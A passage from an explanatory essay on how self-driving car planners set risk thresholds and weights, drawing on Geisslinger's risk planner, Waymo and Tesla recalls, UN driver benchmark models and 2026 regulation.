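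A threshold of 1 on the expected value allows the car to keep its speed but not to brake gently, while a threshold of 200 on the worst case allows it to brake gently but not to keep its speed. The car could also avoid any collision by braking hard to a stop or moving a metre to the side. But a threshold of zero on value-at-risk at 99.9% still allows the car to keep its speed, because this rule permits a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting someone.

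A planner that minimises the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability, treats a remote danger like a probable one. In Geisslinger's simulations without a threshold, such a planner caused a total harm of 27.91, compared with 14.90 for one that minimised total risk. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, which may have exaggerated this difference.

### Who bears the risk

When the 2022 paper applies R_max, it combines the risks of several possible collisions only for the car itself. Geisslinger's dissertation describes the threshold as covering the risks of all road users. A collision with a cyclist would add very little to the car's own risk, since the car's velocity changes by only 0.3 metres per second in the earlier example. A limit on everyone's combined risk would include the risk to the cyclist, but it would apply in the same way whether nine tenths of the total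 fell on the passengers or on the cyclist.

Geisslinger simulated the planner without a threshold and compared it with a selfish version that minimised only the risk to the car. The total risk was almost the same, but its distribution was quite different.

| Planner | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to all others | Of which pedestrians and cyclists | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
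| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |

The totals differ by only 2%, but the selfish planner more than doubled the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Adding R_max to the ethical planner reduced the total and left its distribution largely unchanged.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner estimates everybody's risk from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have measured both vehicles' positions precisely, while the other driver does not know it is coming. The researchers built a planner that also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's movements, and tested it in 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a motorway.

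When the car minimised the average of its own risk and other road users' risk, instead of only its own, its risk rose by 7.5% to 8.7% and the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. At the T-junctions, the car travelled at most 1.2% less far. Minimising only the others' risk gave the worst overall result because it put the car in much more danger. These figures depend on uncertainty levels that the researchers set by hand, and again the other road users did not react to the car.

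People may be willing to accept such a shift. In an experiment by Krügel, participants took on risk themselves to benefit other road users. A lower total risk might still be unacceptable if it is concentrated on one group. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a hypothetical example in which self-driving cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all the remaining victims belong to one group.

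Geisslinger's planner already calculates a risk for each road user, so engineers could set a separate limit for each. They would then have to decide how much risk a cyclist may bear to make a passenger's journey faster, which they can't do by comparing the death rates of trains, planes and cars.

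## Which judgements depend on the situation?

In 2018 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that ordinary situations, such as crossings and left turns, raise important value conflicts for self-driving cars. Much of the earlier debate was about trolley cases, in which a crash is unavoidable and the only choice is whom to harm. For example, the car can either carry on and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

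### Crossings and trolley cases

Himmelreich's argument for ordinary situations has four steps:

1. People decide by feel how much to slow down for a crossing, but software needs something more exact.
2. One person's habits affect few journeys, whereas a manufacturer's software drives all its cars at every crossing, so small differences add up.
3. Slowing down more makes a crossing safer but delays traffic, and the way a car brakes and accelerates also affects emissions and noise. Any setting therefore strikes a balance between values.
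4. People disagree about the right balance, so society has to settle it.

An invented example shows how much the second step matters. Suppose that a fleet approaches crossings 10 million times a day, and that slowing down more adds 2 seconds to each approach and prevents one serious injury per 100 million approaches. Passengers then lose about 5,600 hours a day in total, and the change prevents one serious injury every ten days. No single driver would notice either effect, but the manufacturer has chosen to delay passengers by a total of about 56,000 hours for each serious injury prevented.

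Himmelreich also doubts that cars will face real trolley cases. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) summarises his argument that a car moving slowly enough to make a choice is unlikely to face such a dilemma, while one moving fast enough to face it probably lacks the control to choose.

Keeling replies that trolley cases are useful even if they never happen. No real gas is an ideal gas, but the ideal gas law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature affect each other. Similarly, a trolley case simplifies a situation to show whether one feature of an action matters morally. In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, only the motorcyclist will die. Accelerating causes fewer deaths,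 but Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, which suggests that killing differs morally from letting people die.

Keeling thinks trolley cases are still relevant when outcomes are uncertain. A car that multiplies the probability of each outcome by its badness first needs a definition of a bad outcome, and trolley cases help to supply one. He concedes that algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs would need knowledge that a real car lacks. He also agrees that the car's values need broad acceptance, but adds that society could accept immoral rules.

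These two positions are largely compatible. Himmelreich identifies where a planner's numbers have the most effect, while Keeling offers a way to find out what those numbers should measure. The motorcyclist case is already a problem for a planner that minimises only total risk, because the planner would accelerate. Himmelreich would reply that intuitions about such unfamiliar cases are weak evidence. An engineer cannot learn from either argument how fast a car should approach a crossing.

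### Waiting, passing and slowing down

A driver waiting to turn left may refuse a six-second gap in the oncoming traffic and accept one of the same length a minute later. The second gap is no safer than the first, but the driver has learned something about the traffic. If cars arrive at random at a rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of at least T seconds is

$$W = \frac{e^{qT}-1}{q} - T$$

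With 720 cars an hour, the average wait is about 6 seconds for a six-second gap and 12 seconds for an eight-second gap. With 1,440 cars an hour, the waits are 19 and 51 seconds. Requiring the longer gap adds 6 seconds to the average wait in the lighter traffic and 32 in the heavier. In this model, a driver who has already waited a minute can expect the same further wait as one who has just arrived, but having waited a minute is evidence that the traffic is heavy.

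A planner could count the passing cars and estimate how much delay refusing a gap would cause. Geisslinger's planner looks only two seconds ahead, so it leaves out the wait so far and the wait to come. Copying the drivers would not be a safe substitute, because some accept the later gap out of impatience.

When a car overtakes a cyclist, the right clearance depends on what the cyclist is about to do. American overtaking rules give 0.9 metres and German rules give 1.5. If the cyclist steers half a metre towards the car to avoid a pothole, those clearances shrink to 0.4 metres and 1 metre. A human driver who sees the pothole can wait until the cyclist has passed it. The car's cameras may also detect the pothole, but that helps only if the car uses it to predict the cyclist's path. The checker in *Mosaic*, for example, assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction.

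The right speed near a school depends partly on people the car can't see. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* describes how she got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road in front of the Waymo. It was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone. The girl had minor injuries.

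*Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports Waymo's defence that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. By the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This compares how quickly the car and a person would have reacted in the same situation. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car had shown "appropriate caution", given that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. That question also covers the car's speed before the girl appeared.

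A rough calculation shows how much the earlier speed matters. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Here it fell from 17² to about 6², a drop of 253. A car that began at 15 mph, and braked equally hard from the same point, would have stopped before reaching her, because 15² is only 225. At the 25-mph limit, it would have hit her at about 19 mph. (A car at a different speed would also have been somewhere else when she ran out.)

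The car's map could include the school and its opening hours, and its cameras could detect the crossing guard and the queue. But a planner that adds up the risk to each road user it has detected assigns no risk to a child hidden behind a car. For the planner to account for the school, engineers have to add a probability that someone unseen will run out, as they would at a crosswalk hidden by a parked vehicle.

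### Movement as communication

At a junction between parked cars, a driver often has to creep forward to see and be seen. Suppose the driver sits 2 metres behind the front bumper, the nearest parked car ends 4 metres to the side, and approaching traffic drives 1.5 metres beyond the row of parked cars. When the driver's eyes are 3 metres behind the edge of the row, they can see approaching cars only up to 6 metres away. To see 28 metres, the driver must move forward until their eyes are 25 centimetres behind the edge, and the bonnet then sticks out 1.75 metres into the road.

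Creeping forward works because approaching drivers notice the bonnet and slow down or move over. If a planner predicts that they will carry on regardless, its risk estimate rises with every metre the car advances, and a strict threshold may keep the car at the junction indefinitely. The planner has to predict how people will respond to its movements as well as where they are going. The planner that Huang and colleagues tested on Waymo data predicts a response to each candidate plan, so at least part of this information can be made available to a planner.

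Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting Problem*, analysed videos that people had posted of Waymo cars and of Teslas using the company's self-driving software. They studied how road users give way to each other, which requires communicating who will go first. The cars sometimes failed to give way, and at other times failed to go when somebody gave way to them. The videos show how these failures happen but not how often, because people tend to post unusual moments. For example, when a car slows down near a pedestrian only because its software is uncertain, the pedestrian may mistake this for an invitation to cross.

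Giving way out of courtesy is harder to express as risk. A driver in a slow queue who lets someone out of a side road loses perhaps three seconds and may not make anybody safer. Drivers do it because the other person has been waiting, or because the queue ahead is stationary and they lose no time by it. A planner could measure both facts, but neither would lead it to give way if its formula included only time, risk and comfort for its own passengers.

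Waymo's software has something like courtesy, since the company designed it to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights moved off before the lights went out, because the software had calculated that they might be in the bus's way. Moving aside would have been right for a bus trying to leave a stop, but a school bus's flashing red lights are a signal to stay stopped.

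Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour, and finished updating the cars in November 2025. But NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another Waymo car passing a school bus loading pupils in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

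Whether a self-driving car should cross a solid white line to pass a stopped van depends on why the van has stopped. The British Highway Code lets drivers cross the line, if necessary and the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. If the van is making a delivery, waiting behind it is pointless. If it is at the back of a queue for a red light, passing it means jumping the queue. The probability of a collision may be the same in both cases, so the planner can't decide from that alone. Hazard lights, an open door or a line of cars ahead would help it work out why the van has stopped.

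### Closed lanes and patrol cars

In November 2026, Waymo cars misjudged where they were allowed to drive on freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of them entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 met a traffic break, in which police slow or stop traffic behind their patrol cars while someone clears a hazard. The car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. An officer then swerved into the opening, and the Waymo car returned to the line of stopped traffic.

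On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company soon stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

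Seven Waymo cars had already made similar entries on 18 May, when they drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In June the company updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. By late November it was still working on a remedy for the newer incidents, so the causes of the May entries may not fully explain them.

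A lower risk threshold might not have kept the cars out, because a closed lane can look safer than an open one. Suppose the estimated risk is 4 × 10⁻⁷ for staying behind a swerving truck in the open lane and 10⁻⁷ for using the closed lane, which appears empty. With a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the car may use either lane. If engineers lower the threshold to 2 × 10⁻⁷, the car may use only the closed lane.

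A better risk estimate would help, because people may be working in the closed lane, hidden behind a parked lorry. If the planner accounted for that possibility and estimated a risk of 10⁻⁵, the same threshold would keep the car out as long as it had an acceptable alternative. To make that estimate, the software must first recognise that the cones mark a construction zone. But the lane remains closed even when the workers have gone home and the risk really is low.

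The traffic break on Interstate 280 is a clearer case. The patrol cars were holding traffic back, so the road just beyond them may well have been the emptiest in the area. The risk of driving through the opening depended on what was on the road ahead, but the drivers in the queue didn't need to know what that was. They stopped because the police had signalled them to with the position of the patrol cars. A car using a risk threshold would have correctly stopped only if the danger ahead, or the danger of squeezing past the patrol cars, happened to exceed that threshold.

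A car also has to retain instructions that it can no longer see. Waymo's second recall in November followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would remember the instruction, but a planner that recalculates risk from what it currently detects would not, unless engineers store the instruction as a separate input.

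### Thresholds that change with the situation

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold need not be the same everywhere. Engineers could set a lower R_max near schools, and a rulebook such as Wongpiromsarn's can give each rule its own threshold. This answers the objection for gaps, clearances and speeds, where the right amount of risk varies with facts the car can measure.

Choosing which facts a threshold should depend on is still a judgement about values. Himmelreich points out that damages in US liability law depend partly on the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer could save money by making its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. A planner could easily use a neighbourhood's average income to set its threshold, and that threshold would be conditional, but few people would think it fair.

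Engineers can also get the condition wrong. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop for a lane with potentially impassable flooding on faster roads. It can make sense to respond differently on a fast road, where a stopped car may be hit from behind, but slowing down does not help much if the water is too deep to cross.

Inverse reinforcement learning can also produce weights that change with the situation. *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach et al., 2020) trained a neural network to predict a new reward function for each upcoming round of planning. The network outperformed a method that sorted driving into clusters and fitted fixed weights to each. It did about as well as fixed weights fitted with advance knowledge of the situation, which a car on the road does not have. However, the comparison concerned driving style, so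 it does not show that the predicted weights reflect how much risk is acceptable.

The more the weights depend on the situation, the less data there is to estimate each one. Suppose engineers describe a situation by the type of road, the time of day, the weather, the density of traffic and the number of children nearby, with four levels for each. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The 10,564 recorded moments from Huang and colleagues' Waymo study would provide about ten per combination. Even the side-road example, with only two weights, needed more than 9,000 encounters of each type for a precise estimate.

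Real data would also be spread unevenly. If the four levels of each variable occur 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the time, independently of each other, the most common cell would contain nearly 1,800 of the 10,564 moments. In 667 of the 1,024 cells, the expected number of moments would be less than one. The rare cells include many of the situations where the right setting matters most, such as a crowd of children on a foggy morning.

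Engineers can reduce the need for data by assuming that each variable has a separate effect. A weight then needs one base value and three adjustments for each of the five variables, or 16 numbers instead of 1,024. But this assumption rules out combined effects. A school changes the right speed at 8:30 a.m. but hardly changes it at 3 a.m., whereas a model with separate effects has to apply the same adjustment at both times. A neural network can learn combined effects, but for combinations of conditions without data, it has to extrapolate from others.

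Engineers could not express an officer's order as an amount of risk, however much data they had for each cell. They could set the threshold for passing a traffic break to zero, but that would prohibit passing regardless of the car's risk estimate. The prohibition would also need exceptions unrelated to risk, such as when an officer waves the car through.

A more flexible approach is to give different people different claims on the car. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger if a collision would injure them more severely. The car responds to each claim in proportion to its strength, and may give extra weight to its own passengers. This can represent special obligations that a total of everyone's risk leaves out. But a claim to safety doesn't reflect a person's authority.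 An officer in a patrol car may be better protected than a cyclist, and so have a weaker claim, but still has the authority to stop traffic.

Recordings of human drivers contain evidence of such duties. But if an analyst's model has no feature for the patrol cars, the analyst would mistake a long wait behind them for extreme caution, as with the driver at a red light on an empty road. A car with the resulting weights would wait behind the police, but it might also refuse to pass a parked van.

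## Whose driving should set the standard?

Even if recordings showed exactly how much risk drivers accept when they overtake a cyclist, an engineer would still need a reason to think that a self-driving car ought to accept the same risk. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Driving records only describe what drivers do, so the reason for a car to do the same has to come from somewhere else.

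Which drivers engineers should copy depends on why human driving is worth copying. If the reason is that people drive well, engineers should copy only the best drivers. If the reason is that other road users know what to expect, they should copy the most common local driving, even if it is mediocre. If the reason is that society has accepted certain risks, engineers need to know which habits people would defend if asked, and camera recordings don't show that.

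### Habits that a faithful copy would include

In free-flowing traffic on Britain's 30-mph roads, government measurements regularly show more than 40% of cars exceeding the limit. If a car braking from 30 mph stops just short of a child, a car that starts braking at the same point, equally hard, from 35 mph hits the child at about 18 mph.

Engineers can make the speed limit a fixed rule, but the weights estimated from human driving still reflect drivers' speeding. An analyst using inverse reinforcement learning would attribute the speeding to a high value of time. A car with that weight would also accept smaller gaps at junctions, which the speed limit doesn't prevent.

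Tesla deliberately programmed a common bad habit into a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which let cars roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The car did this only if the speed limit was 30 mph or less and it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and removed the function with a software update. The function worked much like a risk threshold, since the car rolled only when the danger seemed low. But a full stop also gives a driver time to notice somebody they have missed, and a risk estimate based on the people already detected doesn't count that benefit.

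The problem came back in February 2023, when Tesla recalled 362,758 cars for faults that included entering junctions with stop signs without stopping completely. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had driven through red lights or against the direction of traffic. These faults did not necessarily come from imitation. But where most drivers roll through stop signs, software trained to imitate them will do so too, unless engineers select the training examples or add a rule.

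Drivers also treat pedestrians unequally. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent three Black and three white men to a marked crosswalk without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. The men had practised approaching it in the same way. In 88 crossings involving 168 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men before one yielded, and the Black men waited 32% longer. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used six men at one site.

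A planner trained on human driving could learn to yield less often to Black pedestrians without anyone intending it. Suppose that on average one car passes a white pedestrian before a driver yields, and two cars pass a Black pedestrian. If drivers decide independently, each yields with probability 1/2 to the white pedestrian and 1/3 to the Black pedestrian, a difference of 0.69 in log-odds. A neural network trained on camera images could learn this difference directly. A planner that receives only positions and speeds could learn it only indirectly, by yielding less in neighbourhoods where more Black people walk, if its weights vary by place.

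### What passengers and the public want

Passengers may not want the car to copy their own habits either. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues recorded people in a driving simulator and later let them ride in simulated cars with different styles, including their own. The participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They liked the style they thought was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. Asking these people how the car should drive would therefore give a different answer from fitting weights to their driving.

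A later simulator study by Peng and colleagues (2022) supports part of this. Its 24 participants found two styles modelled on human drivers more comfortable and natural than a less human-like one. They found the defensive human style more comfortable than the aggressive one, especially on difficult stretches of road. Participants who like thrills, however, rated the aggressive style as more natural. Both studies are small and asked only the people inside the car.

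The public wants self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a release from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes the survey behind the figure of four to five times as safe. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China. They randomly assigned half to answer about human-driven cars and half about self-driving cars. Each person saw death rates, such as one death per so many kilometres, and rated each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

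The random split is a strength, because nobody had to compare the two kinds of car directly. But the respondents were a convenience sample from one city, and few people intuitively grasp the difference between one death in 10 million kilometres and one in 50 million. The researchers proposed that self-driving cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them, and about a hundred times as safe for people to broadly accept them. If they are right, a car calibrated to be exactly as safe as human drivers would meet neither standard.

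### The average driver and the attentive driver

The average driver is an odd model for a machine, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or new to driving. The average also depends on where people drive and what they drive. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Many older cars lack automatic emergency braking, so a car that has it could beat the average even if its self-driving system made it more dangerous, as long as the braking prevented more crashes than the system caused.

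Society's reasons for tolerating weak drivers also don't apply to self-driving cars. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical city full of cars that all drive as well as an average 18-year-old. Society lets 18-year-olds drive because they are a small share of drivers, they improve within a few years, and other drivers often compensate for their mistakes. None of this would be true of a large fleet whose software stayed at that level.

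Waymo uses a stricter comparison, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the hazard. The company reported in 2022 that, in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, this model driver would have avoided 62.5% of the crashes and its own software 75%. No real person is always attentive, so this standard is well above the average driver.

But the model starts to respond only once a conflict is visible. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* objects that this leaves out whether the driver had already slowed down because the surroundings looked dangerous. Waymo's estimate for the collision near the Santa Monica school leaves this out too.

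### The competent and careful driver as a formula

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a car to handle some dangers at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. It includes two computer models of such a driver as guidance. If a model avoids a crash in simulation, the self-driving car should avoid it too.

The first model reacts to a cut-in as follows:

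1. It notices the other car once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time-to-collision is below 2 seconds, and reaches its full braking of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

The regulation doesn't explain these values. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) say in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that a 2022 document from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association gives some of the background.

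The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger, as a defensive driver would. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) proposed the model and found that far fewer crashes are unpreventable when the driver anticipates danger. The UN added the model to set a higher standard.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from SHRP 2, the large American study with instrumented cars. In each one, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from the video, removed the driver's braking, and let each model take over. With no braking, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

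| | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Start of braking compared with the human driver (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Share of those cases | Later in 79% | Earlier in 74% |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its delay before braking is always 1.15 seconds, whereas human drivers respond to the speed of the swerve. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide is 0.475 metres from the lane marking when the model detects its movement. If the car drifts at 0.5 metres per second, it is 10 centimetres over the marking by the time the model is ready to brake. If it swerves at 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over.

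The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite fault of braking too readily. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. A model that brakes for every small drift may prevent crashes that no human driver could avoid, so a regulator who relied on it would call those crashes preventable.

The comparison includes only drivers who avoided a crash, which may make human drivers look better than they are. The effect should be small, because only three of the 685 events from which the sample came were crashes. The researchers also left out cases in which distraction had contributed or the driver had steered away. However, two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that the sample was unusually careful. If they are right, competent and careful drivers would have reacted even earlier, and the first model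 falls further short of the standard it is named after.

Better models may come. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) uses one set of parameters to model both closing on a vehicle ahead and meeting an oncoming vehicle that strays across the road. But those parameters were set by hand to match human behaviour in the same two situations, so a regulator would want to see the model predict other near-crashes before relying on it.

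### Judging one crash at a time

Courts judge human drivers by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Koopman and Widen propose the same test for self-driving cars. For each crash a car causes, a court would ask what an attentive, sober and reasonable driver would have done to avoid it or reduce the harm. The manufacturer would be liable if the car did worse.

A car's driving can be judged differently from one second of a crash to the next. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman describes a crash in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi from the company Cruise. The robotaxi ran the pedestrian over, stopped, and then pulled over with them trapped underneath.

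- Before the first impact, the robotaxi accelerated towards the pedestrian in the crosswalk, expecting the way to be clear in time. This probably broke Californian law, but the human driver in the next lane did the same. A standard based on usual driving might excuse it, and one based on careful driving would not.
- Once the pedestrian was in its lane, the robotaxi had time to stop before hitting them, but only by reacting faster than an alert person. Any human standard excuses this, although the machine could have done better.
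- After stopping, the robotaxi drove off again and dragged the pedestrian along the street. No reasonable driver would have done that, since they would have remembered hitting someone seconds earlier.

The second point shows that a human standard can be too low for a machine. A court also reaches its verdict after a crash, whereas the planner's numbers must be set beforehand. American negligence law does, however, contain something like a weight. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested that people must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. A manufacturer could apply this rule to a planner, but it would first have to put a price on an injury and on a minute of a passenger's time, and the word "reasonable" does not specify either price.

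### The law in late 2026

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the careful driver over the average one. The UN adopted its first global rules for fully self-driving cars on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The draft rules required a car to be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

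Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the UN rules' approach as a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the car is safe enough. The rules attach no single number to the careful driver. A proposed text for the UN's guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they define this driver and allow for national differences. They could use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both. The text also calls for data on human drivers to be selected appropriately, which leaves the choice of drivers largely to the manufacturer.

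Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British law already holds human drivers to this standard. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposed ten principles to define the standard, and the consultation closed on 9 September 2026. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists the behaviours they are based on, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. Beyond the Vote (2026) expects the full framework by late 2027.

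EU law starts from ordinary manual driving instead. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall level of risk is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account crash data, "competently and carefully driven" vehicles and the state of the art. The regulation also forbids putting the lives of a car's occupants above those of people outside it.

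For automated valet parking, the EU has dropped the comparison with human drivers on one point. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires these cars, which may drive at no more than 30 km/h, to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path. This rule is practical in a car park, where slowing to a crawl causes little delay, but on a city street a car could meet it only by staying parked.

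### What a good fleet record leaves open

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). This is strong evidence that the fleet injures fewer people, and a good reason to want such cars on the road, but it does not show that the cars weigh risk correctly in each manoeuvre.

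Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, two of them while overtaking cyclists. Over the same distance, a self-driving fleet has 18, four of them while overtaking cyclists. The fleet has 82% fewer crashes in total but is twice as dangerous to the cyclists it overtakes. The total may have fallen because automation removes crashes caused by drinking and phone use, which has nothing to do with how much room the cars leave cyclists. Koopman and Widen therefore consider an overall improvement necessary but not sufficient.

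A crash record also doesn't measure progress. If the fleet waits ten seconds longer than necessary at every junction, the 82% figure doesn't reflect the delay. Two fleets with the same crash rate could have very different weights on time, and an engineer couldn't tell from crash counts which fleet's weights were better.

Deaths are too rare to show much yet about how safe self-driving cars are. Koopman and Widen put the US average at about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths in 270 million miles. Even if a fleet had no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would let us conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below one per 90 million miles. The fleet's record also reflects past software, and an update can introduce new faults, as one of Waymo's did around school buses.

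### The case for human norms

Human driving is still a useful guide because people on the road rely on each other's habits. If a self-driving car brakes whenever a neighbouring car drifts slightly, as the Fuzzy Safety Model does, the driver behind has to brake for no visible reason. British regulators want cars to behave predictably around others, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Predictability is a reason to copy habits that others depend on, such as when drivers usually start braking, but it doesn't justify copying unequal yielding to pedestrians, because a pedestrian who expects to wait is in no danger from a car that stops.

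Human norms also have some legitimacy because drivers, police and courts have worked them out over generations, while a manufacturer's weights come from a few employees. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, warn that automation may hand personal decisions to designers and companies with no right or special competence to make them. They count speeding and overtaking among the decisions over which users might keep some control. But a passenger who chooses a faster style also raises the risk for people outside the car. Legitimacy belongs to the norms that people would defend in public, so it supports the rule of stopping at stop signs better than the habit of rolling through them.

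Traffic flow is the hardest case, because the law and the usual behaviour conflict. EU rules require a self-driving car both to respect speed limits and to avoid disrupting traffic. If a car keeps to a limit of 100 km/h while everyone else drives at 110, with 20 vehicles per kilometre, about 200 vehicles an hour have to overtake it. Each overtaking carries some risk. Matching their speed would avoid the overtaking but make any crash more severe.

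The balance changes as self-driving cars become more common. A single car that keeps to the speed limit is an obstacle, but if a third of cars do so, they slow many of the drivers behind them and the usual speed falls. Engineers who then calibrate a car to the surrounding traffic will partly be copying other manufacturers' decisions.

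## How does value-sensitive design choose the numbers?

Value-sensitive design (VSD) starts from what people want a technology to protect, whereas a percentile or an estimated weight starts from what drivers did. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it for computer systems in general, and *About VSD*, the method's own introduction, dates it to the 1990s. It combines three kinds of work:

- In the conceptual investigation, designers list the stakeholders and their values. Direct stakeholders use the technology, as passengers do. Indirect stakeholders, such as a pedestrian or the driver behind, feel its effects without using it.
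- In the empirical investigation, designers find out how people respond to the technology, through interviews, surveys, measurements and trials.
- In the technical investigation, they work out which designs support or obstruct the values, and build one.

Designers repeat these three steps until the results are consistent. If a trial shows that the car frightens cyclists, for example, they may have to add a value to the list as well as change the software.

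### From a value to a parameter

A value such as care for others is too vague to program. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* describes a tool called a value hierarchy, which translates abstract values into norms, and norms into concrete design requirements. A norm states what a value requires in a given setting.

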